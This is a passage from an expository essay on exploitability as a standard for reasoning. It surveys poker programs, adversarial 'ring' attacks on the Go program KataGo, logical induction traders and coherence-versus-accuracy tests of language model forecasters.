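The 2011 method also allowed researchers to measure older programs, including Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's entry in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Bowling and colleagues compared these measurements with how much each program lost to Cepheus over two million games:

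| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 23 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Less exploitable programs mostly did better against Cepheus, which gives some support to the first step of the analogy. But Polaris narrowly beat professionals in 2008 while being exploitable for 235 mbb/g, and Hyperborean 2009 played better than its predecessor but was much more exploitable. Match results are also imprecise. In a match of 100,000 games, the margin of error would be 31 mbb/g, larger than any of the losses in the table.

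Cepheus did well against people. Bowling and colleagues put it on a website, where visitors played over 3.5 million games against it and lost 170 mbb/g on average. Many visitors were beginners, so the researchers took the 821 usernames with at least 500 games and ranked them by their results in half of those games. In the other half, the top fifth still lost 87 mbb/g, more than the 50 mbb/g that professionals commonly aim to win from a weaker opponent.

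Unexploitable play only breaks even in rock-paper-scissors, but it can win in poker because opponents make mistakes that lose money even against a player who never adapts. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that makes poker training software, calls these expected-value mistakes. An example is calling a large bet with a hopeless hand. The paper distinguishes them from frequency mistakes, in which a player chooses among reasonable actions in the wrong proportions. Frequency mistakes lose money only when an opponent takes advantage of them.

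Rock-paper-scissors has only frequency mistakes, such as playing rock too often. Poker is complicated enough that people constantly make expected-value mistakes, and an unexploitable player profits from these without studying the opponent. Cepheus's low exploitability limits its losses, but its winnings come from its opponents' errors. Unexploitability works well as a standard in poker for this reason, and it may not work well in a setting without such errors.

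### Attacking programs that are too large to measure

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips. The version used in the annual competition has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many to compute a best response. Designers therefore relied on abstractions, simplified versions of the game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. If an opponent bet some other amount, the program treated it as one of the sizes in the abstraction.

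Until 2016, researchers could compare these programs only by playing them against each other. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, devised an attack called local best response, which needs only the program's probabilities in the situations that come up in play. It works as follows:

1. The attacker starts by treating every pair of cards it does not hold itself as an equally likely hand for the program.
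2. Whenever the program acts, the attacker asks how likely the program was to take this action with each possible hand, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the program bets with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones, and the two were equally likely before, a bet raises the probability of a strong hand to 75%.
3. When it is the attacker's turn, it considers a fixed set of actions. For each bet, it calculates how often the program would fold, and how often the attacker would win at the end if the program called.
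4. The attacker takes the action with the highest average winnings, on the assumption that nobody will bet again. If every other action loses money on average, it folds.

Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and the attacker could bet another 100. The program would fold 60% of the time, and if it calls, the attacker has a 25% chance of winning. The bet is then worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 100) = 50 chips

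If the attacker would beat 40% of all the hands the program might hold, checking is worth 40 chips, so the attacker bets.

This is a crude way to play, since it looks only one action ahead. Lisý and Bowling nonetheless found that it beat every competition program they tested by an enormous margin. They ran it over 100,000 hands for each setting, with different restrictions on what the attacker could do. Some of the results, in mbb/g, were:

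| Program | Attacker only folds or calls | Attacker also bets the pot or all its chips | Attacker chooses from 56 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |

In the last two columns, the attacker checked or called in the first two betting rounds and used its other options only in the final two rounds.

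A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 mbb/g, giving up 1,000 in one seat and 500 in the other. Allowing for chance, Lisý and Bowling concluded that all four programs could lose more than 3,180, at least four times as much as a player who always folds. Even an attacker who never raised won at least 407, about eight times what professionals aim for.

The competition results had not revealed this. Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in 2016, and every match among the top three programs was decided by less than 24 mbb/g. Lisý and Bowling describe Act1 as the least exploitable program they tested, although it had lost to Slumbot in the competition. They could not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, but expected it to be highly exploitable too, because its designers had simplified its strategy to save disk space.

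### Unexploitable in the wrong game

Both parts of the abstraction caused losses. When the attacker used only bet sizes included in the two Hyperborean programs' abstractions, the programs never had to reinterpret a bet, but they still lost over 4,700 mbb/g. Nearly all of that loss came from grouping hands, because the attacker could base its play on its exact cards while the programs treated all hands in the same group alike.

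Lisý and Bowling then tested a program that did not group hands. To make this feasible, its designers allowed it only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. Even with smaller stacks of chips, the strategy took up almost 2 terabytes. An opponent playing a full best response won only 90 mbb/g when limited to the same four actions, but 2,403 mbb/g when it could choose from the 56 options.

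The program lost so much because it rounded unfamiliar bets to familiar sizes. Suppose a program treats bets of 60 and 140 chips as 100, so it folds equally often to both. An opponent can bluff with 60 and bet 140 with strong hands, losing less when a bluff fails and winning more when the program calls a strong hand. Choosing at random between the two nearest sizes reduced the program's loss only to about 1,981.

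This is non-realizability in a game with known rules. The rules of no-limit hold'em fit on one page, but the program's model left out most of the bets they allow. Self-play gave the program a guarantee about this reduced game, but its opponent was playing full no-limit hold'em.

This result is a problem for the analogy, whose third step is that reasoners should aim to be non-exploitable because they lack a true model of their environment. Poker programs came close to being unexploitable when they had a true model of the game, as Cepheus did, and were badly exploitable when they did not. The result doesn't count against low exploitability as a goal, since testing the programs against the real game exposed the fault. But a reasoner may be safe against every bet it has considered and still be easy to exploit with bets it hasn't.

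### More detail can make things worse

A more detailed abstraction does not always give a less exploitable program. A variant of rock-paper-scissors shows why. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) use it to make a different point in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. In their variant, a win counts double if either player threw scissors.

Suppose a designer starts with a model in which both players can only throw rock. The solution is always to throw rock, and a real opponent can win 1 per game with paper. If the designer adds paper to the model, the solution becomes always to throw paper, because paper beats rock. A real opponent can now win 2 per game with scissors, so enlarging the model has doubled the program's exploitability. The program finds the true equilibrium only once the designer also adds scissors. That equilibrium is to throw rock and paper 40% of the time each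 and scissors 20%.

Something similar may have happened to Hyperborean 2009. Its designers used a much finer abstraction than the year before, and its exploitability rose from 267 to 441 mbb/g. But they had to solve such a large abstraction in fragments, and Bowling and colleagues blame this method for the increase, so the result doesn't show what the extra detail would have done by itself.

The solution of a simplified game need not be the best strategy the simplification allows, and another pair of programs shows this more clearly. Hyperborean 2011 and CFR-BR used the same abstraction. Hyperborean searched for an equilibrium of the abstract game, and its strategy had an exploitability of 106 mbb/g. CFR-BR searched for the abstract strategy that would lose least in the real game, and reduced the figure to 37. Finding this better strategy required access to the full game, which a reasoner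 that has only its own model lacks.

Abstraction is harmless if the details it leaves out don't matter. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) describes a program that learns its own abstraction. The researchers solve the abstraction and test the resulting strategy in the original game. In the bidding game Oshi-Zumo, a player can face up to 625 situations that look the same to an outside observer. Sorting them by their legal moves into as few as five groups was enough to model the game perfectly. The researchers could confirm this because Oshi-Zumo was small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

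### When an attack fails

Local best response can prove that a program is exploitable but not that it is safe. Its attacker plays by the rules of poker, so the worst-case opponent would win at least as much as the attacker does, but we don't know how much more.

Lisý and Bowling demonstrated the gap with a player who calls every bet, whatever their cards. The best response is to wait until all the community cards are dealt, then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34 when it could bet from the start, because it put all its chips in as soon as it was slightly ahead and sometimes fell behind later. It won 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds, and nothing when it could only fold or call. The calling player's strategy never changed, so these differences came entirely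 from the opponent's strategy.

The program that did not group hands is a better example of why an attacker's loss does not show that a program is hard to beat. The attacker lost 536 mbb/g when it used only the program's own four actions, but a full best response with the same four actions would have won 90, and the attacker itself won 2,403 once it had more bet sizes.

The same caution applies to DeepStack, a no-limit poker program. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested it against four versions of an attacker called local best response, which lost between 383 and 775 mbb/g. The attacker still lost when they varied the bets DeepStack could consider. They say these results do not prove DeepStack flawless, but conclude that finding any flaws would take a more sophisticated search than finding those of the earlier programs.

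DeepStack also played 44,852 games against 33 professionals from 17 countries and won by 492 mbb/g on average. It had a statistically significant win over ten of the 11 who finished the full 3,000 games. Brown and colleagues point out that these professionals did not specialise in the two-player game, and that nobody had shown that DeepStack could beat the best earlier programs.

### Solving the game again at each turn

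DeepStack avoids most of the problems of abstraction because it doesn't store a complete strategy. Before each action, it solves the next part of the game from the actual cards and bets. If the opponent bets an unusual amount, DeepStack calculates from that amount instead of rounding it. It looks only a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what each possible hand would be worth after that.

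This is difficult in a game with hidden cards, because a sensible move depends on what the opponent has done with other hands. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates the danger with a simple game. Two players secretly choose heads or tails. The first player receives 1 from the second if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, both choose heads two thirds of the time, and the first player receives 2/3 on average.

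Now suppose the first player correctly believes that the opponent will choose heads with probability 2/3. Heads and tails are then both worth 2/3 to the first player, so choosing heads every time is a best reply. But the opponent can respond by switching to tails and paying nothing. Even in a game this small, a player can hold an exactly correct belief about the opponent, play a best reply to it, and still have a strategy that could hardly be more exploitable.

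Programs deal with this by letting the imagined opponent choose, before the new calculation begins, between playing on and accepting a fixed payment. The payment equals what the opponent could have won against the program's previous strategy. The new strategy must then do well even against an opponent who chooses when to play on, so it cannot rely on a fixed guess about what the opponent holds. If the program calculates the payments correctly and solves the new problem exactly, its strategy is provably no more exploitable than before. DeepStack uses a version of this method and keeps track of the payments as the hand goes on.

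Moravčík and colleagues proved a limit on the exploitability of a program that works this way:

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

Here ε is the largest error in the neural network's estimates, T is the number of rounds of self-play in each calculation, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. With accurate estimates and enough computation, exploitability approaches zero. But to act within seconds, DeepStack considers only two or three bet sizes for its future moves, and the researchers acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer holds. So there is no proven limit on how exploitable DeepStack was in the matches it won, and no exact measurement.

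Brown and colleagues measured the benefit of computing a new response when an opponent makes a bet the program hasn't prepared for. They used a version of no-limit hold'em that ends after the second round of betting, which is small enough to compute exact best responses. Their program had prepared for bets of half the pot and the whole pot, and the opponent bet three quarters of the pot. They compared rounding the bet to a prepared size with computing a new response by looking ahead to the end of the first round.

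At first the new method did worse than rounding. It assumed that the opponent would continue in one particular way after the point where the calculation stopped, and a real opponent could exploit that assumption. When the opponent in the calculation could choose among several ways to continue, exploitability fell well below that of rounding. With 16 ways, the program did almost as well as if it had prepared for the bet in advance. Solving afresh was therefore not enough unless the program also allowed for an opponent who adapts.

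The method also takes little computing. Brown and colleagues used it to build a program for full no-limit hold'em in 700 core-hours, and the program narrowly beat both Slumbot and Baby Tartanian8. They think it is probably far less exploitable than either, but they had to infer this from the smaller game.

### Measurements in 2025 and 2026

For years, researchers mostly reported exact exploitability for tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, which uses six cards and has only 288 information sets. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) argue that results in tiny games are a poor guide to performance in large ones. A program can nearly memorize a tiny game, but in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never met. They also distrust matches between programs as a measure, because A may beat B and B beat C while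 C beats A.

They wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games with millions of information sets, in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. One is a form of liar's dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They then compared seven learning methods over 7,000 training runs. Many researchers had believed that simple methods, in which a program plays itself and gradually makes successful moves more likely, would fail in games with hidden information, and years of matches and experiments on toy games had not corrected that belief. The exact measurements showed that the more elaborate methods designed for such games were no better.

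*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) also measures exploitability exactly. Its experiments include games more than 10,000 times the size of Leduc hold'em, and its new training method reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with the alternatives. For larger games, it uses match results instead. *BluffJAX* (October 2026) likewise reports exact figures for two toy versions of poker and match results for Texas hold'em.

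Kubíček and colleagues also tested their re-solving method both by measuring exploitability and by playing it against an opponent. In small games, it made weak strategies much less exploitable and strong ones only negligibly worse. Battleship was too large for exploitability to be calculated exactly, but they reported that a program using the method won over 80% of its games against an opponent that did not use it.

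When an exact best response is too hard to compute, researchers can train a program, called an attacker, to search for one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses this approach to test Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game liar's poker. The attackers won about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly but only about 0.25 against later ones. For comparison, a player who won every round with a successful bid would get 2 units per round. A better attacker might have won more against Solly.

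Such an estimate can be negative, which is impossible for true exploitability. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm's *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) reports this for a game about dividing troops between battlefields, because the trained attackers failed to find a reply as good as an equilibrium strategy.

For language models, only match results are available so far. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues had several models play 5,000 hands each against their company's program. The best of them, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb/g, compared with 1,362 for the much older GPT-4. GPT-5.3 made large re-raises before the first shared cards were dealt only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could have folded to them. The company's program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it could not exploit this pattern. Provost and colleagues therefore say that their test detects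 expected-value mistakes but not frequency mistakes, and that the models are probably far more exploitable than their losses suggest.

For full no-limit hold'em, the best available measurements are still match results and lower bounds. In September 2026, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm reported a new program that can bet any amount and taught itself to play in four days on a single graphics processor. Over 900,000 hands, it was level with Slumbot, a former competition winner. They also tested it against local best response, a simple attacker, and reported a value of −1,623 mbb/g. They present this value with the program's other match results, so the minus sign most likely means that the program lost. If so, it would have lost less than half as much by folding every hand.

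## Opponents outside the guarantee

The guarantee of an equilibrium strategy in poker holds only against a single opponent, who can win only what the player loses. Most people play at tables with several opponents, where the guarantee fails. Even against one opponent, a program may beat the best players in the world without having the guarantee.

### Three or more players

*Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) uses the Lemonade Stand game to explain the problem. Each player sets up a stand on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. In equilibrium the stands are equally spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to do this.

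Suppose the ring is a clock face with three players. Alice computes the equilibrium 12, 4 and 8, and takes 12. Bob computes 1, 5 and 9, and takes 1. Carol computes 3, 7 and 11, and takes 7. Each has played part of an equilibrium, but Alice and Bob are one hour apart instead of four. Alice would have done better at 10, three hours from both of the others. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

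The same thing can happen in games where one player's gain is always another's loss, so it isn't merely a failure to coordinate on a shared interest, such as the lemonade sellers' interest in spreading out. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each show heads or tails. If one coin differs from the other two, its owner pays the others £1 each. If all three match, nobody pays. In one equilibrium everyone tosses a fair coin, and in another everyone always shows heads. Each player averages zero in both. Now suppose Alice tosses her coin while Bob and Carol always show heads. She shows tails half the time and pays £2 whenever she does, so she loses £1 per round on average.

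An equilibrium ensures only that nobody gains by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game this also protects the other player, because a change that doesn't help Bob can't hurt Alice. With three players, a change by Bob can hurt Alice and help Carol. If all three are tossing coins and Bob switches to always playing heads, nobody's average changes. If Carol then does the same, she and Bob each gain 50p per round at Alice's expense.

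Bob and Carol can do this without speaking, but Alice can stop them by always showing heads herself. If they collude, they can secretly toss one coin before each round and both show the result. Alice then differs from them half the time whatever she does, and loses £1 per round on average. In poker, colluders can also tell each other their cards, or keep raising to drive a third player out of a hand, and split the winnings.

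With more than two players, it is also unclear what baseline to measure exploitability against, because the game may have no single value. Different equilibria can give the same player different payoffs. For example, any two-player game that isn't zero-sum becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no decisions and whose payoff offsets the other two players' total. The new game keeps all the equilibria of the original. Brown and Sandholm mention this construction to make a different point, that finding an equilibrium in a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as finding one in a general two-player game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

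### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm concluded that no concept from game theory gave them a convincing target for six-player poker. They aimed instead to consistently beat human professionals, and built Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

Pluribus developed a rough strategy for the whole game by playing against copies of itself for eight days on a single 64-core server, using a form of counterfactual regret minimisation. Brown and Sandholm estimate that this would have cost about $144 at cloud computing prices. During a match, Pluribus follows the rough strategy in the first round of betting and usually calculates a more detailed one for later rounds. Beyond the look-ahead in this calculation, each player can follow the rough strategy or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often, as in the earlier two-player work of Brown and colleagues.

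With more than two players, a program can still minimise its regret, but doing so no longer limits how much it can lose. In the coin game, Alice could have no regret against two colluders and still lose £1 per round, because every fixed choice would lose just as much.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two experiments. In one, a single copy of the program played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The professionals played under fixed aliases, so they could study one another's habits, and shared $50,000 according to their results. Pluribus won an average of 48 mbb/g, after a statistical correction that removes much of the luck. In the other experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 mbb/g from them.

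These win rates are high against players of this quality, but uncertain. The standard error in the first experiment was 25 mbb/g, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/g. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was winning (a one-tailed test) and got a p-value of 0.028. Ferguson's own loss of 25 mbb/g was not statistically significant.

Neither experiment measured what a team could win from Pluribus. The professionals did not know who else was taking part, and each was paid for their own results, so they had little opportunity or reason to cooperate. When copies of Pluribus held most of the seats, they could not deliberately collude either, because the program doesn't adapt to its opponents and could not identify them. The results show that Pluribus beats strong players who each play for themselves. Its loss against the worst possible group of five opponents is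 unknown.

Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that their methods have no known strong performance guarantees beyond two-player zero-sum games, and they present the success of Pluribus as evidence that such methods can work well without those guarantees. They also caution that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top humans, then began to lose as people gained experience against them. They suggest that this may have happened because the programs' training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

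Jeary and Turrini (2023) write in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that it is still an open question which strategy should count as optimal, even in very small zero-sum games with several players. They propose measuring safety against the worst result that a player's own starting strategy could produce, instead of against the value of the game. Whenever an opponent plays less damagingly than that worst case, the player records the difference as a gift. The player may try a riskier strategy to exploit the opponent only when the gifts collected so far cover the additional risk.

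They developed and tested this for two players, and expect that similar methods could work for more. The baseline always exists, but it can be very low. In the coin game, Alice's worst case is a loss of £1 per round if she tosses her coin, and more with any other strategy, so a method guaranteed to do no worse than the baseline could still lose her £1 per round.

### A superhuman program with a blind spot

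If the extra players caused these problems, we would expect a very strong program for a two-player game to be hard to exploit. Go seems an ideal case. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Nothing is hidden or left to chance, and programs train on the real rules instead of an abstraction. An idealised form of self-play provably leads to an equilibrium.

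KataGo, a freely available program that learned by playing itself, is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but only with a two-stone handicap, meaning he started with two extra stones on the board. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, people in the Go world thought beforehand that even one win would be a success.

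In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their attacker started with a random neural network and played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not inspect its internal workings. Because an untrained attacker would have lost every game to the full program, the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

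A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker lured KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead on points under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

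They repeated the training against this protected version and got a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With ten million steps, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

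These results put a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability, as local best response does for poker programs. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players alternate colours, the value of the game is 0. An attacker that wins 97.3% of its games averages 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, so KataGo's exploitability with 4,096 steps is at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.

The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily. KataGo was part of this circle while playing at a superhuman level, although researchers had argued that such circles become rarer as players improve.

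People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the same kind of attack against several other Go programs, including some whose code is not public.

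KataGo weakens the first step of the analogy, the claim that game-playing programs succeed because they minimise their worst-case loss. It became superhuman while remaining almost as exploitable as a Go program can be. It also had a true model of the game, so having one is not enough to make a program hard to exploit. Cepheus, the limit hold'em program, had a true model too, but we know it is hard to exploit because researchers calculated the best response to it, not because it won matches. Nobody can do that calculation for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions.

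### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, except against versions with little or no search. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the improved program, and the retrained attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 steps of search.

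In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In the first, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, so that each new defender learned from the latest attack. In the second, they trained a new program with a transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods of points, which might explain why it misjudges large rings, whereas a transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

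All of these programs lost many games to newly trained attackers:

| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers in the table all used some form of ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo, which would needlessly give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board position stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 steps of search, but worked less well against deeper search.

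The nine-round defence shows why success against known attacks is weak evidence. The final defender could reliably beat all eight earlier attackers, and any human who understood one kind of ring could have handled the others just as easily. Yet Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that had never played the earlier defenders, and it won 81% of games against the final one at 512 steps. Training it took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender. Since the transformer did not remove the weakness, they suspect that self-play causes it. Playing only against a copy of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions that both copies misjudge.

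Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), report more encouraging results for a network that mixes both designs. They started games from 24 positions in which a ring had already formed. The original attacker succeeded in 70% of games against a purely convolutional network, but only 24% against the mixed one. Both networks were small and had learned from human games. Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, a test that every defence failed in the experiments of Tseng and colleagues.

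The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker that beat the nine-round defender at 512 steps won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, and they think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough variety of attacks. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

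### Which traders count

Nobody expects a Go program to hold up against a perfect opponent, so Tseng and colleagues had to decide which losses to treat as failures. They wanted a program that avoids game-losing mistakes a human would not make, and that an attacker cannot learn to beat without a lot of computation. The logical induction criterion also limits opponents by computing power, but the limit is part of its definition, which considers only polynomial-time traders.

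This class is more demanding than the Go researchers' standard in one respect, because it limits how long a trader may take to choose each day's orders but not how much work it would take to discover that trader. The ring attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train, but a person could use its strategy once it was known. In logical induction, a simple trader that exploits a blind spot counts even if nobody ever finds it.

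A logical inductor also keeps adjusting its prices, while the copies of KataGo in these tests did not learn between games. An attacker could therefore keep beating KataGo in the same way indefinitely, but an efficient trader that exploited a similar weakness in a logical inductor's prices could make only a limited total profit from it.

Collusion gives traders in a logical inductor's market no additional power. They bet only against the reasoner, at public prices, so for any given sequence of prices, a coalition wins exactly the sum of what its members win. In the coin game, collusion works because Bob's choice changes what Carol can win from Alice.

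A coalition can still succeed where each member would fail alone. In the earlier example, two sentences are priced at 20 and 30 cents, and at least one must be true. If one trader keeps buying only shares in the first sentence and another only shares in the second, each could lose without limit, because its own sentence might be false. Together they pay 50 cents for a pair of shares worth at least a dollar. But a single program can place both traders' orders by running their polynomial-time programs one after the other, which still takes polynomial time. The combined program is therefore already in the class, so a logical inductor cannot keep offering those prices.

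The same argument covers any finite coalition. Unlike poker players with hidden cards, the members have no private information to share, because each can run a copy of the others' programs. Pooling their money doesn't help either. Each trader in the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues bets from its own budget, but the combined program is also on the list and has its own budgets. An infinite coalition may need more computing time than the class allows, as does the trader in the existence proof that merges all the others.

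A single trader with more computing time can exploit a logical inductor, although no finite coalition of efficient traders can. Suppose each day brings a new sentence about whether the result of some calculation is even, and the calculation for day *n* takes 2^n steps. If half the results are even and no efficient trader can find a pattern in them, the logical inductor's prices for these sentences settle at about 50 cents. A trader with exponential time can do each calculation, buy or sell accordingly, and wait for the proof before betting again. It makes about 50 cents each time and can go on forever, but the market still meets the logical induction criterion because the criterion only covers efficient traders.

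The choice of the class of traders therefore decides which losses count as faults in the reasoner. If the class is very narrow, almost any reasoner meets the standard. In the earlier example, each day's new sentence is provable on odd days and disprovable on even days. If every trader had to place the same order each day, none could profit from a reasoner who always priced it at 50 cents, so the reasoner would never have to learn the pattern.

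If the class of traders included every program that eventually finishes its daily calculation, no reasoner that is itself a program could satisfy the standard. One such trader could run the reasoner's own program to find out the day's price in advance. It would then know whether to buy or sell each of the self-referring sentences described earlier, and would profit every time. Requiring orders to vary continuously with the posted price wouldn't stop it, because its order wouldn't depend on that price at all.

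Polynomial time lies between these extremes and is mathematically convenient, since combining two efficient traders always gives another, but it is only loosely related to what real opponents can do. The class includes a trader that takes n^10 steps on day *n*. By day 1,000 this trader needs 10^30 steps, far more than any existing computer could perform in a day. A trader that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is excluded, even though it needs only two steps on day 1,000 and about a thousand on day 10,000. The excluded trader takes fewer steps than the included one until about day 174,000, more than 470 years after the start.

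No match record can show that a real reasoner's opponents belong to the class of efficient traders. Suppose someone has recorded every bet an opponent made over ten years, and how long each took to calculate. An efficient trader could have made the same bets, because a program can contain a list of them. But a trader outside the class could have made them too, since the two may not bet differently until centuries later. A real opponent may also have information that no amount of computing on past prices would reveal.

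A long record without heavy losses also doesn't show that no opponent could inflict them. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to practise and analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its blind spot for ring-shaped groups of stones before they trained a program to look for weaknesses.

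## Experiments on forecasters: coherence against accuracy

Researchers can measure separately how much a bettor could win from a set of forecasts and how accurate those forecasts were. If being hard to exploit is a good standard for belief, forecasts that are harder to exploit should also be more accurate. Most recent experiments on this question use language models, because a model can answer thousands of related questions in separate sessions, with no memory of its earlier answers.

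General ability could make a forecaster both coherent and accurate, so a correlation between the two would not show that coherence itself improves accuracy. To test that, someone has to make forecasts more coherent and measure how their accuracy changes.

### Putting a price on inconsistency

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

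- A happens: 50%
- B happens: 50%
- both happen: 40%
- at least one happens: 80%

A ticket on A plus a ticket on B always pays the same as a ticket on "both" plus a ticket on "at least one". Each pair pays two dollars if both events happen, one dollar if only one does, and nothing otherwise. But the first pair costs $1.00 and the second costs $1.20, so a trader can buy the first, sell the second and keep 20 cents.

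If the prices never moved, the trader could repeat this forever and make an unlimited profit from even a tiny inconsistency. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market maker who changes the prices as the trader bets. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to q receives ln(q/p) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is false, where ln is the natural logarithm and a negative amount is a loss. The arbitrage measure is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee.

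In the example, the trader does best by raising A and B to 55.52% each, and lowering "both" to 34.82% and "at least one" to 76.22%. The new prices are coherent, because each pair now adds up to 111.04%. If both events happen, the trader's profit is

2 × ln(0.5552/0.5) + ln(0.3482/0.4) + ln(0.7622/0.8) ≈ 0.022

or about 2 cents. The profit is the same if only one event happens, or neither. Paleka and colleagues count forecasts as inconsistent if the guaranteed profit is at least one cent, which is roughly what a trader could make from someone who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

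The researchers used ten consistency checks, covering negations, paraphrases, conditional probabilities and other relations. They started from 242 questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions based on news articles, and built 500 sets of related questions for each check. They tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, most of them with and without written reasoning. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check more than half the time.

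They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, as in the miser's game. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Models with less arbitrage in their forecasts tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was 0.62 for questions from the forecasting sites and 0.49 for news questions, but it varied widely between checks. For one check on conditional probabilities it was 0.92 and 0.71 respectively, but for the check in the example above it was only 0.20 and 0.02. For negations it was 0.60 for the forecasting sites and −0.36 for news, where the more consistent models tended to be less accurate.

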